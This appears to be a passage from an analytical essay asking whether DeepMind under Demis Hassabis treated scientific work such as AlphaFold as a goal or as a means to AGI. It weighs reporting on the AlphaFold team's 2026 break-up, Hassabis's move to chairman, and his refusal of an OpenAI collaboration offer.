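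The remark is good evidence that Hassabis would rather do science than sell products. It was awkward to say when his job was to compete with ChatGPT, so it is more credible than the usual talk about missions. It also matches what he did when he had the choice, since DeepMind put little effort into chatbots until Pichai demanded one.

It is much weaker evidence that he would rather do science than build AGI. If things had gone as he says he would have preferred, DeepMind would still have been working towards AGI in the lab, out of the public's sight, while releasing admired scientific results. A critic might say this is exactly the arrangement they object to.

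Hassabis's choices after ChatGPT are also harder for his defenders to explain. He already ran Isomorphic Labs and could have worked there full time, but he took charge of the merged laboratory and led the development of Gemini for more than three years. He might say that he had to stay in the race to influence how it ended. At Stanford he said AGI is arriving in the "most ferocious competitive environment" in history, and worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories. That is a respectable reason, but it means he gave most of his time to AGI rather than medicine.

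### One slogan, two readings

Hassabis still explains DeepMind with the slogan about solving intelligence and then everything else. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), a Chinese summary of his October 2026 interview with the Wall Street Journal, presents this as the company's strategy from its first day, which was to build AGI and then use it on unsolved scientific problems rather than confining it to emails and slides.

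Defenders can say that the second step, using AI for science, is the purpose of the first, building general intelligence, just as an astronomer might spend twenty years building a telescope in order to study stars. On this view, AlphaFold was part of the second step and came early because predicting protein shapes turned out not to require general intelligence.

Critics can point to the order of DeepMind's two steps, which were to solve intelligence and then use it to solve "everything else". Taken strictly, that order makes any work that doesn't help solve intelligence a distraction until the first step is done. AlphaFold only does biology, so on this reading it was worthwhile only if it taught DeepMind something about building AGI or brought in the people, money and goodwill to continue. "Everything else" is also broad enough to include advertising and weapons as well as cancer, so a company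 could carry out both steps faithfully without doing any science.

The Google executive Manyika leaves the same ambiguity when he introduces his conversation with Hassabis. He calls AlphaFold the "first proof point" for the vision of using AI to understand the universe. A proof point can be a scientific test of whether an idea works, or something a company shows people to persuade them.

When science and general AI need the same people, someone who wanted AGI for the sake of science would protect the science even if the AGI programme suffered, while someone who wanted science for the sake of AGI would drop it when it stopped helping. But someone who cares only about science might also move everyone to general AI once it looked like the faster way to make discoveries. The claim that science was the purpose is therefore compatible with almost any reorganisation, and its supporters shouldn't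 count every one as confirmation.

### What the science gave the general models

Science could also have been a means in an innocent sense. DeepMind might have worked on Go and proteins to learn how to build AGI by starting with easier problems. If so, the methods it developed for them should appear in its later general models.

AlphaGo fits this well, because the reinforcement learning that made it strong is now part of how AI companies train language models, but AlphaFold fits badly. In Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis says both systems learn which possibilities are plausible and consider only those. This describes AlphaGo accurately but AlphaFold 2 only loosely, because AlphaFold 2 doesn't search through possible shapes in that way. Its network learned from measured structures and works out the positions of the atoms fairly directly.

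AlphaFold 2 drew more concretely on language research. It relies heavily on attention, the technique at the centre of Google Brain's Transformer, which lets a network learn which parts of its input are relevant to one another. Words far apart in a sentence can depend on each other, and so can amino acids far apart in a chain. General AI research thus helped the protein project a lot, but much of what the AlphaFold team added concerned protein geometry, which is of little use in a chatbot.

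Google hasn't published everything that went into Gemini, so some lessons from AlphaFold may have reached it. But judging by what is public, proteins were a poor choice for a laboratory that wanted practice at building AGI. This doesn't favour either of the other two explanations, that Hassabis wanted to solve the problem for its own sake or that he wanted the reputation it would bring.

Mathematics better supports the view that science was the purpose. Hassabis told Manyika that Deep Think, a version of Gemini, had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for the best school students. He also said he had "no doubt" that general-purpose models like Gemini would form the backbone of any future AGI. If a general model can do mathematics and then help with physics or biology, the AGI programme is producing a tool for science. But an Olympiad medal, like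 the Go match, is also the sort of result that newspapers report.

People moved between the projects more freely than methods did. The AlphaFold 2 paper's 34 authors include David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team; Oriol Vinyals, who led the StarCraft project and later helped to lead Gemini; and Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Gemini. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, the memos to staff that Google published on 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis credit Kavukcuoglu with 13 years at DeepMind. Pichai writes that he started its deep learning team and led the way on its Atari program and on WaveNet, which generates speech.

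DeepMind's senior people were therefore never split into one group that cared about science and another that cared about AGI. This counts slightly against the idea that the science was a front, since companies don't usually assign the people running their main project to a front. But names at the end of a long author list often belong to managers who gave advice or resources, and the paper doesn't show how much time Kavukcuoglu or Vinyals spent on proteins.

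### The end of the AlphaFold team

In late July 2026 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reports that DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors over the previous year. Some went to projects built around Gemini, and others to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or Isomorphic. Nearly a quarter of the papers' full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. DeepMind confirmed the moves.

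A month later, the talent-data company Zeki counted 13 departures among 29 AlphaFold 2 authors, or 45%. The two figures are probably compatible, because the Financial Times counted full-time DeepMind staff across more than one paper, while Zeki counted authors from only one. That paper has 34 authors, so Zeki must have left out five. Its wider analysis excludes managers and executives, so it may have dropped people like Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu, who are still at Google. Leaving them out would raise the percentage.

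Isomorphic may account for most of the gap. DeepMind treats a move there as a transfer, but Isomorphic is a separate company, and anyone using public career information could easily record it as a departure. A quarter of 29 is about seven people, so the two counts would agree if six of Zeki's 13 had gone to Isomorphic. Neither article lists the names, so this is a guess.

Some of the coverage also got the date wrong. The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* put the break-up "less than a year" after the prize, but the Academy announced the prize in October 2024, about 21 months before the Financial Times published its report. The claim may still be partly true, because a DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American in August 2026 that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. Some of the team must have moved by the summer of 2025, within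 about ten months of the prize or even before it.

An early date would be consistent with critics' view that DeepMind lost interest in proteins as soon as it had its Nobel. It would be equally consistent with the view that the work was finished, because DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 in May 2024.

The Harvard biologist Debora Marks and the CASP co-founder John Moult defend the decision. Marks told Scientific American that she would "do exactly the same". Moult, who thinks DeepMind chose proteins because success would be easy to recognise, imagined its managers saying, "they did it. What's the next mission?" He doubted that the break-up would do much harm, since other groups have taken up the work. Neither works for DeepMind, and biologists would be the most likely to object if it had abandoned something they needed.

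Their argument works well against the claim that a laboratory devoted to science would have kept the team together, since scientists regularly finish projects and start new ones. But by Hassabis's own account, this project wasn't finished. He told Manyika that he had dreamed for over twenty years of simulating a whole cell, so that biologists could run most of their experiments on a computer. He called AlphaFold 3 the "next step on the ladder", with chains of reactions, then a yeast cell, and eventually a whole organism still to come. DeepMind or Isomorphic may continue this work with different people, but it is odd to break up a team of specialists just after describing decades of work for them.

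Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science programme, gave the official explanation. For nine years, he said, DeepMind had concentrated on grand challenges and given each project a concrete goal, but "the strategy has evolved". It still runs projects on single problems, but it is now also building systems based on Gemini that can assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work.

Kohli's statement is what one would expect if the defence is right. If AGI was always meant to be a tool for science, DeepMind should build fewer specialised programs as its general ones improve. But one would also expect the statement from a company that wants its Gemini product used everywhere. The best way to tell the two explanations apart would be to count how many AlphaFold authors still work on scientific problems. Those working on enzymes, fusion or genomics clearly do, but those on Gemini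 projects may or may not. The published accounts list the areas they moved to, but not how many people went to each.

The clearest individual cases count against the claim that science was the purpose. Earlier in 2026, John Jumper and his AlphaFold colleague Jonas Adler joined Code Strike, a Google team working to improve Gemini's programming and catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. Jumper had won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry about a year before. Better programming might eventually speed up science, as better electricity supplies might, but that doesn't make it scientific work. Google evidently put catching up ahead of whatever Jumper would have done next in biology. It's less clear what Jumper wanted. He may have volunteered because he found the work interesting, and by June he had announced that he was leaving for Anthropic, another company that builds general AI.

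The team's break-up is also hard to explain if AlphaFold was cover. If Google valued the team mainly for its reputation, breaking it up was a strange decision, because it led to headlines about a company dismantling its own Nobel-winning project. A cynic could answer that the Nobel is permanent, so Google could keep the prestige after it stopped paying for the research. But DeepMind still pays for some of the work. The database and prediction server are still running, and EMBL, the European laboratory whose bioinformatics institute hosts the database, announced that DeepMind had renewed their partnership and that the database now matched the latest protein sequences. Keeping the database up to date is cheap compared with training Gemini, so this is modest evidence that somebody at Google still cares about biologists.

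### Three readings of August 2026

On 5 August 2026, about a week after the news about AlphaFold, Google announced that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He kept his job at Isomorphic. Kavukcuoglu took over operations, with responsibility for Gemini, frontier AI research and the Gemini app.

If Hassabis left willingly, his departure is evidence against the view that he used science as a means to AGI. He told staff that AGI was "close at hand", and by October, according to 程, he expected it within two or three years. Someone who had pursued science for the sake of AGI would be unlikely to give up control of the models so close to achieving it. If Google pushed him out, his departure is evidence only about Google.

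According to Google, Hassabis was moving to something more important. Pichai wrote that he and Hassabis had long discussed a role in which Hassabis could give his full attention to "actively shaping the future of AGI". Hassabis wrote that he wanted time to focus on the big picture. In a public post, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable (2026), he mentioned long-term strategy and "accelerating scientific breakthroughs".

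In Semafor's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, Albergotti (2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking, who said that nobody forced him out. He had struggled to find satisfaction as a technology executive and had gradually handed his duties to Kavukcuoglu. Albergotti, who interviewed him in June, thought he seemed uninterested in talking about Google's AI products and had lately been most animated about Isomorphic. One person predicted that he would be happier in the new job and probably win another Nobel.

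Nolan's (2026) first account in Fortune, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, was fairly neutral, describing the announcement as formalising a shift towards AGI strategy and science. Five days later, Nolan reported it in the context of delayed models, departing researchers and a transfer of power to California. One engineer said they had never seen Hassabis walk around the part of the office where people work on Gemini. A former employee called him "known but not seen". Google replied that he was frequently in the London office and covered both time zones.

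These accounts conflict less than their tone suggests. In all of them, Hassabis had drifted away from Gemini well before August, and an earlier appointment supports this. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (June 2025) reported that Pichai had made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, answering directly to Pichai, and that Kavukcuoglu would move from London to California but still answer to Hassabis in his other job as DeepMind's chief technology officer.

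That fits Semafor's claim that the change was at least a year in the making, but it fits Fortune's account equally well. The chief executive would have ended up with a deputy who reported to Pichai whether he was shedding duties he disliked or his boss was taking them away.

Neither group of sources is ideal. People familiar with Hassabis's thinking probably know him and may like him, while Fortune's engineers saw the effects but did not hear the conversations. Most likely, Hassabis was bored with running a product division and Google was content to see him go. Semafor itself reports an executive saying that people at Google felt the change would speed up AI development.

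If that account is right, Hassabis's change of job in August 2026 is fairly good evidence that he didn't want control of Google's AI models for its own sake. It is weaker evidence that he prefers science to AGI, because he didn't become a full-time biologist and Pichai's description of the new job is mostly about AGI.

Google's priorities are clearer. Kavukcuoglu told staff, in a memo quoted by Axios, that his "primary focus" was the Gemini roadmap "as we progress toward AGI". Pichai put him in charge of the models and the app, and gave the celebrated scientist an advisory role in both. A company whose main purpose was science would have reversed those roles. Science has become one of several things Google does with AI, but that doesn't make it a cover for the company's AGI programme, which Pichai discussed openly in his own message to staff.

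### The offer from OpenAI

Hassabis had been much less willing to share control around 2019, when he turned down OpenAI's proposal that the two laboratories collaborate if either got close to AGI. An OpenAI executive made the offer over dinner in Silicon Valley. The people who described it to Dastin said OpenAI wanted to make sure neither laboratory cut corners on safety.

If AGI is only a tool for science, it shouldn't matter very much who finishes it. Biologists could use OpenAI's AGI as well as DeepMind's, and a pact would have made a dangerous race less likely. The refusal therefore shows that Hassabis cared about who built AGI as well as the discoveries it would bring. This contradicts the simplest version of the defence, in which he cares only about the discoveries.

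Rivals suspected as much. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind and was by then backing OpenAI, wrote in a 2016 email that DeepMind wanted "one mind to rule the world". Musk was an alarmed competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence. There are less sinister explanations for the refusal. Hassabis reportedly believed that he was the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. He had also told staff that DeepMind's technology was superior, and if so, DeepMind had less to gain than its rivals from a promise to share.

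Google's interests may also have mattered. Alphabet's executives wouldn't even let DeepMind become a separate unit, so they would presumably have objected if it had promised its most valuable secret to a competitor. Nobody has said whether Hassabis asked them. The decision shows that he wanted AGI to be DeepMind's, but because no scientific project played a part in it, it doesn't show whether he worked on proteins to help bring that about.

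### Curing disease to win people over

The strongest evidence that Hassabis sees science partly as a means is his August memo explaining why he would be spending more time on Isomorphic. He wrote that he had always believed improving human health should be AI's most important use, and that it was time for AI "to prove its unequivocal value to the world". He asked what better way there was to do that than by helping to cure diseases like cancer.

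He apparently said something similar to the Wall Street Journal in October. According to 程, he thinks that people are anxious about powerful AI because they see many superficial applications, and that curing serious diseases with AI would be the most effective way to get them to accept it.

Here DeepMind's head is proposing medical science as a way to make the public more comfortable with AI. This is much closer to what critics allege than Hodson's remark about DeepMind managing its publications so as not to frighten people. He thinks AGI is a few years off and that society isn't ready for it, so he has a practical reason to propose this.

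But he made both statements in 2026, about work he hopes will succeed in future. They can't show that he had public opinion in mind when he chose proteins in 2016, when few people outside the field were worried about AGI. He could also want to persuade people and still care about the patients, just as a doctor who hopes a new vaccine will win over sceptics may have developed it to stop people dying.

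Both motives would lead Hassabis to do the same thing as long as the most useful research is also the most popular. They would lead to different choices if Isomorphic had to pick between a widely feared disease and an obscure one that its programs suited better. So far it has worked mainly on cancer and immune disorders. Cancer is the obvious choice for someone who wants to impress the public, but it also kills about ten million people a year, and cancer drugs earn their makers a great deal of money.
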